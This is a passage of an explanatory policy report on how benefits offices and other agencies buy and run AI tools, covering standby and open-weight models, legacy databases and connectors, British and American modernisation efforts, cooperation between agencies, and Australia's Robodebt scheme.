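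The office could spend less by using one model for daily work and keeping a second on standby. Running 200 test claims through the standby model every quarter would cost £1,600 a year. A sample of 200 measures accuracy to within about four percentage points if the model is right 90 per cent of the time, so this check would reveal a serious decline but could easily miss a fall from 90 to 88 per cent. The office would need to run the full test before relying on the standby for more than a few days.

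The office should also check whether the two models fail on the same claims. Suppose each gets 200 of the 2,000 test claims wrong. If both models get only 20 of the same claims wrong, comparing their answers would reveal most of the errors. If they share 180, the second model would still protect the office against losing its supplier, but comparing answers would reveal few of the errors.

### Running an open-weight model

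No supplier could have withdrawn an agency's own copy of an open-weight model on the evening of 12 June. An agency also does not need to retest a model every quarter if the model never changes. Open weights are therefore attractive for tasks where errors are serious and the current model is good enough.

An agency that runs a model itself takes over the supplier's work. Its engineers have to keep the servers secure and available, limit misuse, and decide when an old model has become worse than the alternatives. They also have to test the exact version they run, because engineers often compress a model to fit on cheaper hardware. Compression can change the model's answers, so the publisher's test results may not apply.

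The cost depends mostly on scale. If suitable servers cost £120,000 a year and one and a half engineers cost £150,000, the office would pay £270,000 a year to run its own model. That makes no sense as a replacement for short summaries that cost £4,000 a year in tokens, but it is closer to the £200,000 bill for an agent that reads every document in a claim. Three offices that shared the servers and engineers would pay £90,000 each, if the equipment could handle all their claims.

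Adopting an open-weight model does not end an agency's dependence on the supplier of its other software. An office could run a freely available model inside its current supplier's case management software and still be unable to leave that supplier, because the software holds its claim histories and connections. It might then have reduced its dependence on a model company that was fairly easy to replace, while keeping its more expensive dependence on the software supplier.

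### Building in the public sector

A government can build the platform itself. Britain's Incubator for AI, a team inside the government, has developed Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants. Officials can inspect and change the tools without waiting for a supplier, and other departments can reuse them. But the Guardian reported in 2025 that Humphrey used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The team had more control over the platform than a Palantir customer has, but it still depended on outside companies for the models.

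Public institutions can also build the model. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with open weights and code and detailed documentation of its training data. Outsiders can therefore examine it more thoroughly than most commercial models. A public model still has to pass the same tests as any other, because one built for research and many languages may not read a payslip correctly for a benefits office. A public model also needs continued funding for new versions. If that funding stops, agencies will have to choose between an ageing public model and commercial suppliers.

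Public development could also make testing less independent. If a central government team builds the claims assistant, writes the test claims and reports the results, it has the same reason as a company to present its product favourably. Benefits offices should be able to add their own test claims, and someone outside the team should publish the failures. Offices also need the right to choose another product, because a compulsory public system can be harder to leave than a commercial one.

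Few small offices can afford to build either a platform or a model. Most could more realistically aim for a main supplier, one tested standby, and enough practice to handle urgent claims when neither works. An office could switch both models off one morning a year and have caseworkers process that day's most urgent claims by hand. If caseworkers could not find the payslips without the assistant, the office would find out while it could still switch the assistant back on.

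## Old computer systems and poor data

If the AI tool were unavailable, the benefits office's caseworkers would fall back on the database that stores claims and issues payments, which may be decades old. An AI tool leaves a legacy system like this in place, reading from the database and sending results back, usually through a connector, a program that translates between the two. Even if the contract requires full logs and an easy override, the connector or the database can make both useless.

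### One claim, there and back

Imagine that the payment database dates from 1988. The hospital cleaner applied online and gave her pay as £370 a week, but the database's only income field is for monthly pay. A clerk multiplied her pay by four and typed £1,480. Nothing in the database now shows that her employer pays her weekly.

At two each morning, the connector copies a few fields from every claim into a file for the scoring system. It cuts each note to 40 characters, which removes a colleague's warning about months with five paydays. Each night's file overwrites the last, so if the cleaner appeals in March, nobody can show what the scoring system received in January.

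The scoring system compares £1,480 with her wages for a five-payday month, as before, and recommends stopping her payments. Its own log is complete, with the score, time and model version, but an auditor who reads only that log will see a correct calculation and no sign that the input was misleading.

The caseworker phones the cleaner, finds the mistake and rejects the recommendation. But the old database accepts only three codes, for "pay", "suspend" and "stop", and none of them shows that a person checked and rejected the flag. Her reasons stay in the newer case management software. A month later the connector sends the same £1,480, and the same flag appears on a colleague's screen. If caseworkers reject 400 flags a year, and colleagues wrongly accept one in twenty when they reappear, 20 households lose their payments because of the missing code.

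The caseworker also corrects the cleaner's income in the case management software. But the connector does not carry that correction back to the database, and the debt recovery team took its own copy of the database in the spring. In July the team sends the cleaner a demand for money she doesn't owe.

The office could close these gaps without touching the old database.

| Where the gap is | What goes wrong | Possible repair |
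|---|---|---|
| Typing the claim into the database | The pay frequency disappears | Store it in a separate table under the same claim number |
| The nightly file | Nobody can see what the tool received | Keep every file until the time for appeals has passed |
| Sending the decision back | The database can't record a rejected flag | Keep a list of rejections and check it before showing a flag again |
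| Copies held by other teams | The old income stays in use | Send each team a dated list of corrections and ask it to confirm them |

Each repair is fairly cheap, but the office has to find the gap first, and somebody has to maintain the repair afterward. A good first step is to trace ten claims by hand from application to payment and back.

Parts of this chain exist in real services. People can apply online for Pension Credit, a British benefit for older people on low incomes. But caseworkers then have to retype the information into several separate legacy systems, according to the *State of digital government review* (2025) from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The tax authority's systems in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, need extra software to share data with newer programs. In extreme cases, an organisation that supplies data to another can't get the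 data back, so it can't check whether its corrections have arrived.

### Records that don't match

Good connections between systems don't help if the records are wrong. In a National Audit Office survey, 62 per cent of 87 government bodies named access to good-quality data as a barrier to using AI. In DSIT's survey, 70 per cent of respondents did not consider their organisation's data well coordinated or a single reliable source.

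The scoring system has to match each claimant with the right employer's report, but the two agencies may spell her name differently or hold different addresses for her. If the matching is correct 99 per cent of the time, 2,000 of the office's 200,000 households will have somebody else's wages beside their claim. The Ministry of Justice's free tool, Splink, can link a million records a minute, which makes matching practical. The office still has to check a sample of matches by hand, and the caseworker should be able to see how certain each match is.

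Sharing more data would give the benefits office more records to check a claim against. In evidence to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the Reform think tank criticised officials' aversion to risk in sharing data, while Suresh Renukappa and colleagues pointed to public worries about giving sensitive data to private companies that develop AI. Sharing also creates more copies to correct when a record is wrong, so the office should probably agree with another team how corrections will be passed on before sending it any records.

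### What only the supplier knows

Whoever builds the connector has to know what each field means. In the benefits database, code 7 might have meant "lodger" until 2009 and "adult child" afterwards. If only the present supplier's engineers remember the change, a rival has to guess and will charge for the risk. It might quote £500,000 to rebuild connections that would cost £300,000 with good documentation, and the office would pay the extra £200,000 on top of its other switching costs.

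The present supplier can also charge for access through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to request data from another. If the supplier charges 5p for each record and the office scores 200,000 households every month, using an outside scoring system will cost an extra £120,000 a year. The fee doesn't apply to the supplier's own scoring system, so a rival whose price is £100,000 a year lower would still cost more overall. A fee can be fair, since APIs cost money to build and secure, but the office should agree a limit in advance.

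DSIT found a similar problem in local councils, where obstruction by legacy suppliers, high API costs or both make it hard to connect systems. Hosting can also lock an agency in. The Cabinet Office told MPs that many legacy systems run on "a very small number of cloud providers" and are difficult to move until they are repaired. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) named legacy systems and vendor lock-in as two of four barriers to digital government, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large companies.

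A benefits office can depend less on its vendor by writing a data dictionary, which lists every field, its meaning and the date of each change. The people best able to write it are usually close to retirement, so the office should start before it plans to switch vendors.

### How much of the British estate is legacy

The UK Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025) reported that an estimated 28 per cent of central government systems were legacy in 2024. The government had promised repair plans for the 72 systems it considered most at risk, but 21 still had no funding for the work. The committee concluded that old technology and poor data were putting AI adoption at risk.

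The 28 per cent comes from DSIT's review, which drew on the views of more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. Answers from central government ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, and about 15 per cent of all respondents could not estimate the size of their legacy estate. DSIT describes the figure as an average across organisations, which isn't necessarily the same as a share of all systems. For example, if 50 per cent of a small agency's 10 systems and 10 per cent of a large department's 1,000 systems are legacy, the average is 30 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of all the systems are legacy.

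The figure could also be too low, because DSIT's definition is narrower than the one most private companies use. It covers systems that are at the end of their life, out of support, impossible to update, no longer cost-effective or too risky. A system that meets none of these criteria could still lack a way for caseworkers to record an override, such as a code for a rejected flag.

The figure of 21 unfunded systems is firmer, and DSIT found a likely cause. Half of its respondents said that money for repairing legacy systems often goes to something else. The driver licensing agency, for example, had to move funds to pay for changes in electric vehicle policy. Repairs to an old database that still works are usually easier to delay than a new policy with a minister and a launch date. The problem is longstanding. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted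 11 government-wide digital strategies in 25 years, all of which aimed to deal with legacy systems.

### The promised repairs

The committee asked DSIT to explain within six months how it would fund repairs to the riskiest systems, measure the cost of fixing and neglecting old systems, track the funding, and remove barriers to good data. In HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), published in June, the government accepted all four recommendations and set target dates between October 2025 and January 2026. By December 2025 the Government Digital Service, DSIT's central technology team, was working with the Treasury to stop departments from spending repair money on other things, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025).

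Progress became harder to see after DSIT suspended its reporting scheme for legacy systems in 2025 because it burdened departments. When a member of the House of Lords asked in April 2026 how much of the 28 per cent had been repaired or retired, the minister replied that a comprehensive account was "currently unavailable" (Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026)). She added that £20 billion for digital priorities would help pay for repairs, but the government had not yet set targets.

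In May, DSIT moved the deadlines for measuring legacy costs and tracking repair money from January to autumn 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of DSIT's letter to the committee, attributes the first delay to the time needed to find enough staff and money. The UK government's *Understanding our digital systems* reports that a fuller survey was postponed from June to autumn because the team responsible was not fully in place.

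Then in July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and moved responsibility for digital matters to the culture department. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) said the changes raised questions about where the Government Digital Service would go. Individual departments carry out the repairs, so the reorganisation need not stop them. But it is especially important to keep track of who promised what during a reorganisation, and the public still cannot check how many of the 21 systems now have funding.

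DSIT had some good reasons for its caution. In another letter, it refused to rank systems for repair across government because its 2024 data were out of date and left out the health service, police and councils. It also argued that its severity scores did not reliably show where staff waste the most time on workarounds (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026)). A database that few caseworkers use may be a serious security risk, while a secure one may make them type everything three times. Beyond the Vote also reports that DSIT gave the committee a list of risky systems but asked it to keep the list confidential for security reasons. Publishing such a list would help attackers, but DSIT could safely publish just the number of systems repaired each year.

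### Older systems in Washington

The United States has no total either, because OMB does not require agencies to report which of their IT investments are legacy, although GAO recommended nearly a decade ago that it have agencies identify the systems that need modernising. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO instead asked 24 large agencies which three systems each most needed to modernise, and scored the 69 systems they named on age, support, security and cost.

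The 11 worst systems were between 23 and 60 years old, with a median age of 41. Eight used outdated programming languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security weaknesses. Only three had complete modernisation plans. Six had partial plans, and two, at Defense and Energy, had none. The Defense system was the oldest, at 60. The department calls a system legacy only if it is due to retire within three years, so its definition could exclude a 60-year-old system that nobody plans to retire.

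These are the worst cases, so they don't show how old the typical federal system is. GAO also reports that the 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79 per cent of their IT budgets, on operating and maintaining existing systems in 2025. That figure includes maintenance of newer systems, so it doesn't measure legacy spending alone. DSIT estimates that even private companies that lead in digital technology spend close to 60 per cent of their technology budgets on operations and maintenance.

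### Replace, wrap or wait

The benefits office's main options are to replace the old database, wrap it in a modern interface that handles requests from newer software, or delay the AI project. In this illustration, the old database costs £900,000 a year to run and a modern one would cost £300,000, in line with DSIT's finding that legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain.

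| Option | Extra spending | Total over ten years | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | £6 million over four years | £11.4 million | The project overruns or drops functions that staff need |
| Wrap | £400,000, then £60,000 a year | £10 million | The old database stays, with one more connection to maintain |
| Delay the AI | None | £9 million | The wait has no end, and the office loses any benefit from the AI |

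Replacing the database becomes cheaper than wrapping it only after about 12 years, or almost 17 if the replacement costs 50% more than planned. A manager with a four-year budget will therefore tend to choose the wrapper, even if the office expects to need the database for another 20 years.

Replacement can fix all four gaps in the cleaner's case, but it can also go badly wrong. The US Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records before it began a fourth in 2017. According to GAO, the department paused the fourth in 2023, after installing the new system at five medical centres, because veterans and clinicians said it did not meet their expectations. Satisfaction later improved, but users at those centres were still generally unhappy in 2025. Agencies have finished other replacements, including three of the ten critical federal systems that GAO listed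 in 2019. Offices can reduce the risk by moving in stages. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is starting with small benefits such as Severe Disablement Allowance, whose new service was due in December 2026 (UK government's *Upgrading outdated legacy systems*).

A wrapper can bring quick results. The Home Office and the driver licensing agency built an interface that lets 41 police forces retrieve a driver's licence photo on a handheld device. DSIT reports that it makes roadside checks up to 66 per cent faster and has saved more than 500,000 police hours. However, police officers only have to view a photo, while a caseworker has to send a decision back to the old database, which has no field for the reason. The wrapper would have to store the reason separately, which would create two official records that may disagree.

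Delaying an AI tool is safest when it could stop payments and the office can't record why someone overruled it. But repairs to seven of the ten systems GAO identified in 2019 were still unfinished in February 2025, so an agency that held off on AI until its repairs were done would probably still have been waiting. The benefits office could set a date to review the delay and meanwhile use AI for work that sends nothing back to the database, such as translating letters.

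### Whether AI makes modernisation cheaper

AI coding tools could change this calculation, because they can read old programs, explain them and rewrite them in a modern language. DSIT tested the tools at Defra, Britain's environment department, and told MPs in May 2026 that the tools had done nine months of work in four weeks, according to Beyond the Vote. Defra's staff then continued without DSIT's help and set up their own programme for old applications. DSIT extended the pilots to four more public bodies. The minister in the Lords called the pilots "extremely successful".

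Completing nine months of work in four weeks is about ten times as fast, but the figure is DSIT's own and depends on the accuracy of the nine-month estimate. It also covers only a small part of a large job. *Defra Ramps Up £300 million Digital Overhaul to Tackle Legacy IT* (Horton, 2025) reports that Defra had already invested more than £300 million in modernising its technology and services. Defra's decision to continue is better evidence that the tools are useful, because its own teams had seen the results.

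Suppose rewriting code accounts for £2 million of the £6 million cost of replacing the benefits office's system. If AI cuts that to £200,000, the project costs £4.2 million and the ten-year total falls to £9.6 million, slightly less than the wrapper's. A tenfold cut in coding costs therefore saves only 30 per cent of the project's cost, but that can be enough to make replacement the better choice.

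The remaining £4.2 million pays mostly for moving data, testing, training and running both systems at once. Costs like these have reduced the savings from earlier projects. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) examined an American fund that had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects. Of the six completed projects that expected savings, four saved less than planned, for reasons that included higher migration costs and the removal of planned functions. By June 2025, projects across the fund had saved $13.5 million of an expected $1.06 billion. GAO did not find this surprising, since most of the savings were due in 2027 or later, but the case for the fund still depends mostly on forecasts.

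AI may also reduce some of these other costs. It can draft tests and compare records, and it could write most of the data dictionary by working out from the code what "7" meant before and after 2009. The dictionary might help the office's independence more than a cheaper rewrite would, because the present supplier would no longer be the only company that understood the database. To do this, the office needs a copy of the source code and the right to show it to another company's AI, and an old contract may not provide either.

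AI tools may also find security flaws faster than departments can fix them. A British trial of AI found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026). Some flaws have no simple fix. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can't remove some weaknesses in its 51-year-old system without modernising it.

Before the benefits office relies on a rewritten database, it should run a year of past claims through the old and new versions and compare every payment. If one in a thousand of its 2.4 million monthly payments differed, staff would have 2,400 to investigate for each month of claims, and some of those differences will be mistakes the old system had been making for decades. Even a perfect match would not help the cleaner, because a faithful rewrite still has one field for monthly income and no code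 for a rejected flag. Someone who knows the caseworkers' job therefore has to specify the missing fields before the AI starts on the code.

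## Cooperation between agencies and with the public

Caseworkers know which fields a database lacks, engineers can specify them, and contracting officers can require the supplier to build them. These people often work for different managers and may never meet. Cooperation begins with getting them to talk before anyone signs a contract, and extends to other agencies and to the claimants affected by the results.

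### One team for one purchase

Federal agencies need a process for convening a cross-functional team when they buy AI. The team helps draw up a first list of risks. OMB also wants privacy officials involved from the planning stage, when the agency defines what it needs. For the benefits office's scoring system, the team might divide the work like this.

| Member | Task | What the member gains |
|---|---|---|
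| Contracting officer | Turns the team's demands into a tender and a contract | Requirements that bidders can't easily misread |
| Lawyer | Secures rights to data and logs, and checks the appeals process | The evidence to defend a decision in court |
| Engineer | Finds out what the old database can send and receive | A say while changes are still cheap |
| Privacy officer | Limits what the supplier may collect and keep | Control over claimants' files before they leave the office |
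| Programme manager | Decides which mistakes matter most and pays for the checks | A system that fits the budget and the work |
| Caseworker | Tries the screen on realistic claims | A tool she can disagree with |

Bringing staff together does not supply expertise that none of them has. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes a two-day meeting of legal, programme and contracting staff from the military's Maven programme. They discussed which data rights the government needed to keep future purchases competitive. Afterwards, Maven officials still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses for AI.

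### Six difficulties in 13 purchases

GAO reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at Defense, Homeland Security (DHS), GSA and Veterans Affairs (VA), along with 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. It also interviewed officials at Commerce. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so the sample can't show how common each problem is across government. But officials at all five agencies reported difficulties in the same six areas.

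| Challenge area | An example from the officials |
|---|---|
| Access to subject matter experts | A VA team buying AI for benefit claims lacked the expertise to set good criteria for choosing a supplier |
| Protection of government data and intellectual property rights | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a model's damage assessments with states because it had not obtained the rights |
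| Traditional purchasing timetables and contract approaches | VA leaders said a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years to award |
| Defining requirements and contract terms | Maven began without clear requirements, so officials could not hold suppliers to weekly deliverables |
| Early testing and continuous evaluation | Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet |
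| Pricing and overall cost | A supplier proposed charging the Army about $300,000 a year per combat vehicle for AI licences |

The Army rejected that proposal, which would have cost more than $500 million a year. Staff on another Army project, Linchpin, told GAO that buyers often budget for training a model but overlook the computing it will need for years afterwards.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have missed key deadlines, so FEMA used an existing one. This limited the AI terms it could add, so it could not require the supplier to keep testing the tool after the award, which was one way of improving it. By February 2026, FEMA had retired both this tool and the damage assessment model.

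VA's claims team found the department's standard security language out of date and started writing its own. VA officials told GAO that government-wide contract language would help. GSA's new clause provides some, but only for products built on large language models.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

Officials at the agencies told GAO that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. Some had colleagues who had already made the same mistakes. VA, for example, bought a system to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses and alert crisis responders. It retired the system in January 2023, before full use, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. The staff recorded no lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

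Failed purchases are particularly worth recording, since suppliers will tell other buyers about the successful ones. Faults in working systems are worth recording too. FEMA staff noticed that the damage assessment model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months, during which colleagues elsewhere in the country could have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses.

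OMB's 2025 purchasing memorandum gave GSA 200 days, until October of that year, to develop an online repository where agencies could share contract clauses, negotiated prices and other material about buying AI. But the memorandum says only that agencies "should" contribute. GAO's main finding was that Defense, DHS, GSA and VA were not ready to contribute because they did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. As of September 2025, their policies did not require them to, even at GSA, which manages the repository.

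In April 2026 GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its purchasing officials to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. All four agreed. DHS set a deadline of 31 July 2026 and VA set one of 1 August, while the published replies from Defense and GSA gave no date. In mid-July, 15 months after OMB's memorandum and shortly before those deadlines, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. GAO updates that status only after confirming what an agency has done, so the agencies may have made progress that the list did not show.

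A rule requiring agencies to write up their lessons is probably necessary because the person who writes one up gains little from it. Suppose the benefits office's contract manager spends six hours describing how an export lost the dates on payslips, which costs the office £240 at £40 an hour. If 30 other offices each save ten hours by reading the entry, they save £12,000 between them, but the first office gains nothing until another office shares a lesson it can use. However, a rule could also fill the repository with vague advice such as "engage stakeholders early". The contract manager's entry would be far more useful if it included the faulty export, the sentence missing from the contract and the supplier's price for the repair.

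### Testing once for many agencies

Agencies can share purchasing and testing as well as advice. GSA runs a set of performance tests on the leading models on USAi, its shared AI platform, and tracks the results over time. GSA officials told GAO that they need this to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, describes agencies "solving the same problems over and over and over again in different ways". GSA now handles the purchasing and testing, and agencies pay a platform fee plus usage costs. Konkel (2026) reports in *GSA wants other agencies to borrow what's working on tech* that GSA has also invited federal employees to see technology that worked in its own offices.

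British MPs have made a similar complaint about isolated pilots, according to CADE's *UK government’s AI ambitions face critical gaps, warns public accounts committee*.

An agency that joins could save months, but it still has to test the model on its own work. GSA's tests may show that a model summarises documents reliably without showing that it can count the paydays on a cleaner's payslips. Agencies that pay should also get the full results, including the failures.

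### Federal, state and local governments

A gap in one government's contract can hinder another's work. FEMA, for example, had a model that found damaged buildings in aerial images but could not share the results with state partners in the recovery. To avoid this, a federal contracting officer has to ask the states what they will need before writing the tender, and buy the right to share it. The states would then get the maps sooner, and in return could send FEMA corrections from regions where it expected the model to be less accurate.

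GSA's repository is open only to federal executive agencies, so a state benefits office can't use it to look up how a federal agency negotiated access to a supplier's logs. GSA could publish the contract wording and keep the negotiated prices private.

Many states could use shared wording in their AI contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77 per cent of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. These shares don't measure the strength of each clause, but some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so an omission can last for years.

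States also need someone with the authority to cooperate with other agencies. Many new state AI leaders lack staff, funding and authority, according to a survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers (StateScoop, *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge*, 2026). These leaders can attend meetings with federal agencies but may be unable to make their own state's departments apply what they learn there.

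### A coalition that began in San José

Local governments have built their own network, the GovAI Coalition. In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked suppliers about privacy and data use, but the suppliers were hesitant to answer. Officials in other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. A year later the coalition counted 1,600 practitioners from more than 500 agencies. By the spring of 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies, San José Spotlight reported.

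The coalition's main products are documents that members can copy and adapt. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) lists an AI policy and manual, an incident response plan, a vendor agreement, a vendor registry and the fact sheet for suppliers. Members later added an algorithmic impact assessment form and a buyer's guide to language models. The coalition also suggests who should handle each document, so a town that has never bought AI can see how to divide the work. It recommends that purchasing and legal staff take the fact sheet and vendor agreement, that the cybersecurity team take the incident plan, and that the agency's AI expert bring everyone together regularly.

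The GovAI Coalition lets suppliers join most of its activities but excludes them from those that may involve procurement, because taking part could disqualify them from later bids. This also lets officials share their experiences with a supplier without that supplier present.

In April 2026, San José's council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. Khaled Tawfik, the city's chief information officer, said this would secure the coalition's future and give it access to philanthropic money (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*). Macasero reported in The Mercury News that a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation would fund the change and that board members would serve as individuals. They could speak more freely than official representatives but could not commit their cities to using a template.

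The coalition's growth shows that agencies want help, but there is much less evidence that the help has improved their systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counted the coalition among the pioneers of responsible AI purchasing, though one of the authors worked for San José on AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends San José's approach of reviewing riskier purchases more closely and wants states to make supplier fact sheets mandatory. Neither organization measured the effects on residents. There appears to be no published comparison of contracts signed with and without the coalition's templates. An evaluator could start by checking how many of 50 contracts of each kind gave the agency test results, usable logs and a way to leave.

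The most plausible benefit of a shared form is bargaining power. A supplier could lose much more business by refusing to complete a form that 900 agencies might use than by refusing one town's form, which risks a single small sale. But each agency signs its own contracts, and a hurried official can still leave the form out.

### A say for staff

Caseworkers see faults that a purchasing team could not have predicted, but their managers have to give them time to report them and a reason to think someone will act. The benefits office could release three caseworkers for four hours a month each to collect flags that looked wrong, which would cost £5,760 a year. The analyst would check how often each problem occurred, and the programme manager would have to reply in writing within a month. Once someone had reported the five-payday error, other caseworkers would not have to rediscover it, and the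 office could demand a repair.

Staff have their own interests, which can bias their reports on an AI tool. A caseworker who fears for her job may exaggerate the tool's faults, and one with too many files may welcome a bad tool that saves time. Staff may also share assumptions about claimants that only claimants would question. The office should therefore treat staff reports as reasons to investigate, and check them against a sample of claims.

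### When the public stopped a fraud system

In a well-documented case in the Netherlands, organised opposition ended a government system called System Risk Indication, or SyRI. The system combined data from different public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. A 2014 law authorised it, and the authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. They did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them, and the government would not disclose the risk model.

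Privacy and civil rights groups campaigned against SyRI, joined by FNV, the largest Dutch trade union. Residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods also protested, and the city's mayor stopped the project there in 2019. The groups sued the state, alongside other claimants including the National Clients' Council, which represents benefit recipients. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life because the system was too opaque and too hard to check. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

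The campaign stopped SyRI more than five years after the law had passed, but opponents had little chance to improve the system. Claimants could hardly object to a score they didn't know about, so organisations with lawyers had to act for them. The court ruled on the law and its safeguards, but did not measure how often SyRI flagged the wrong people.

Amsterdam consulted people much earlier about Smart Check, a model for flagging welfare applications that might need investigation. An advisory council that included benefit recipients opposed it. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city went ahead with a live pilot in 2023, then abandoned the model because it was biased and worked no better than caseworkers. The pilot's results seem to have mattered more to that decision than the council's objections.

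A benefits office can ask claimants questions they can answer from their own experience. A hospital cleaner can explain that she is paid weekly and that she doesn't understand a letter about "income variance", though she can't tell from her own case whether a model discriminates. The office has to ask before it finalizes the requirements, pay people for their time, and publish what it changed and what it refused to change. This consultation gives the office test cases that its staff might not think of, and gives claimants a chance to prevent a payment from being wrongly stopped.

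People who attend public meetings may not be typical claimants. Someone with two jobs is unlikely to come to a meeting on a Tuesday afternoon, and a well-organised group can make its own problem look like everyone's. Phone interviews with randomly chosen claimants would reach some of the people who stay away.

### What cooperation costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If each of the six team members in the benefits office takes two weeks to review a purchase and then passes it to the next, the review takes 12 weeks. If they all review it at the same time and then spend a week settling disagreements, it takes three. Some delays come from real disagreements, such as when the privacy officer wants to delete logs that the lawyer wants to keep for appeals. Someone must have the authority to settle these, or the team will keep meeting until the deadline forces a decision.

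Sharing the work can also make it unclear who is responsible. The office may assume that GSA tested a model for bias, while GSA assumes that the office will test it on its own claims. If a state refuses aid to a family because of a federal damage map, each government can blame the other. A written agreement should name who performs each check, who can switch the system off and who responds to the family. The wider team can advise on these decisions, but a 12-member committee is poorly suited to handling complaints.

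Confidentiality limits what agencies can share. Negotiated prices may be commercially sensitive, examples of mistakes may contain claimants' details, and a description of a security flaw can help an attacker. Secret test claims are especially hard to share. If 30 offices hold the same set and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, there is about a 45 per cent chance that at least one will. A shared evaluator could keep the claims, run the tests and send each office only the results, but the offices would then have to trust the evaluator without seeing the claims.

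Cooperation can spread mistakes as well as knowledge. If a test shared by 30 offices includes no claimant with five paydays in a month, all 30 may approve the same faulty system, and each may take the others' approval as reassurance. An office that finds a failure when testing local claims should report it to whoever maintains the shared test. That person needs paid time to correct the test and a list of everyone who has used the old version.

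## Institutional habits that slow reform

Even agencies with enough money, skilled staff and good contracts often put off checking their systems, partly because of how they reward, blame and reassign staff. An agency can pay someone to correct a shared test and still find the work half done a year later, because other tasks had deadlines and this one did not. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, is an unusually well-documented example of such delays.

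### A wrong average

Robodebt was a simple automated calculation with no machine learning. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims benefits. Even if she reports everything correctly, the calculation gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming.

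Income averaging could be legitimate if other evidence showed that a person's income was steady. Robodebt used it without that evidence and left people to prove that they owed nothing. Averaging worked particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains.

Before the scheme began, the department's own 2014 analysis showed that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The arithmetic was simple enough to check by hand, so a lack of technical skill does not explain why the government kept using averaging until November 2019. The scheme affected half a million people, and Santow and Sacher (2026) estimate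 that addressing the injustice cost taxpayers about A$2 billion.

### Where the warnings stopped

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy and law, objected first. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director there, wrote that the law required officials to assess income fortnight by fortnight (quoted in The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). The department's lawyers also doubted that averaging was lawful. But according to LSJ, a legal magazine, there is no evidence that anyone sent the lawyers' advice to Human Services at the time.

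Social Services sent its objections in January 2015. Mark Withnell of Human Services forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Their reply did not address the legal problem, and Withnell removed references to averaging and new legislation from a draft briefing for the minister. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

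Others tried to stop the scheme once it was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people. The Canberra Times reported that she retired in mid-2017 after her warnings went unheeded. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also ruled against averaging in individual cases. The tribunal did not publish these first-instance decisions and the department did not appeal them, so the department could accept a ruling on one debt and keep using the method for everyone else.

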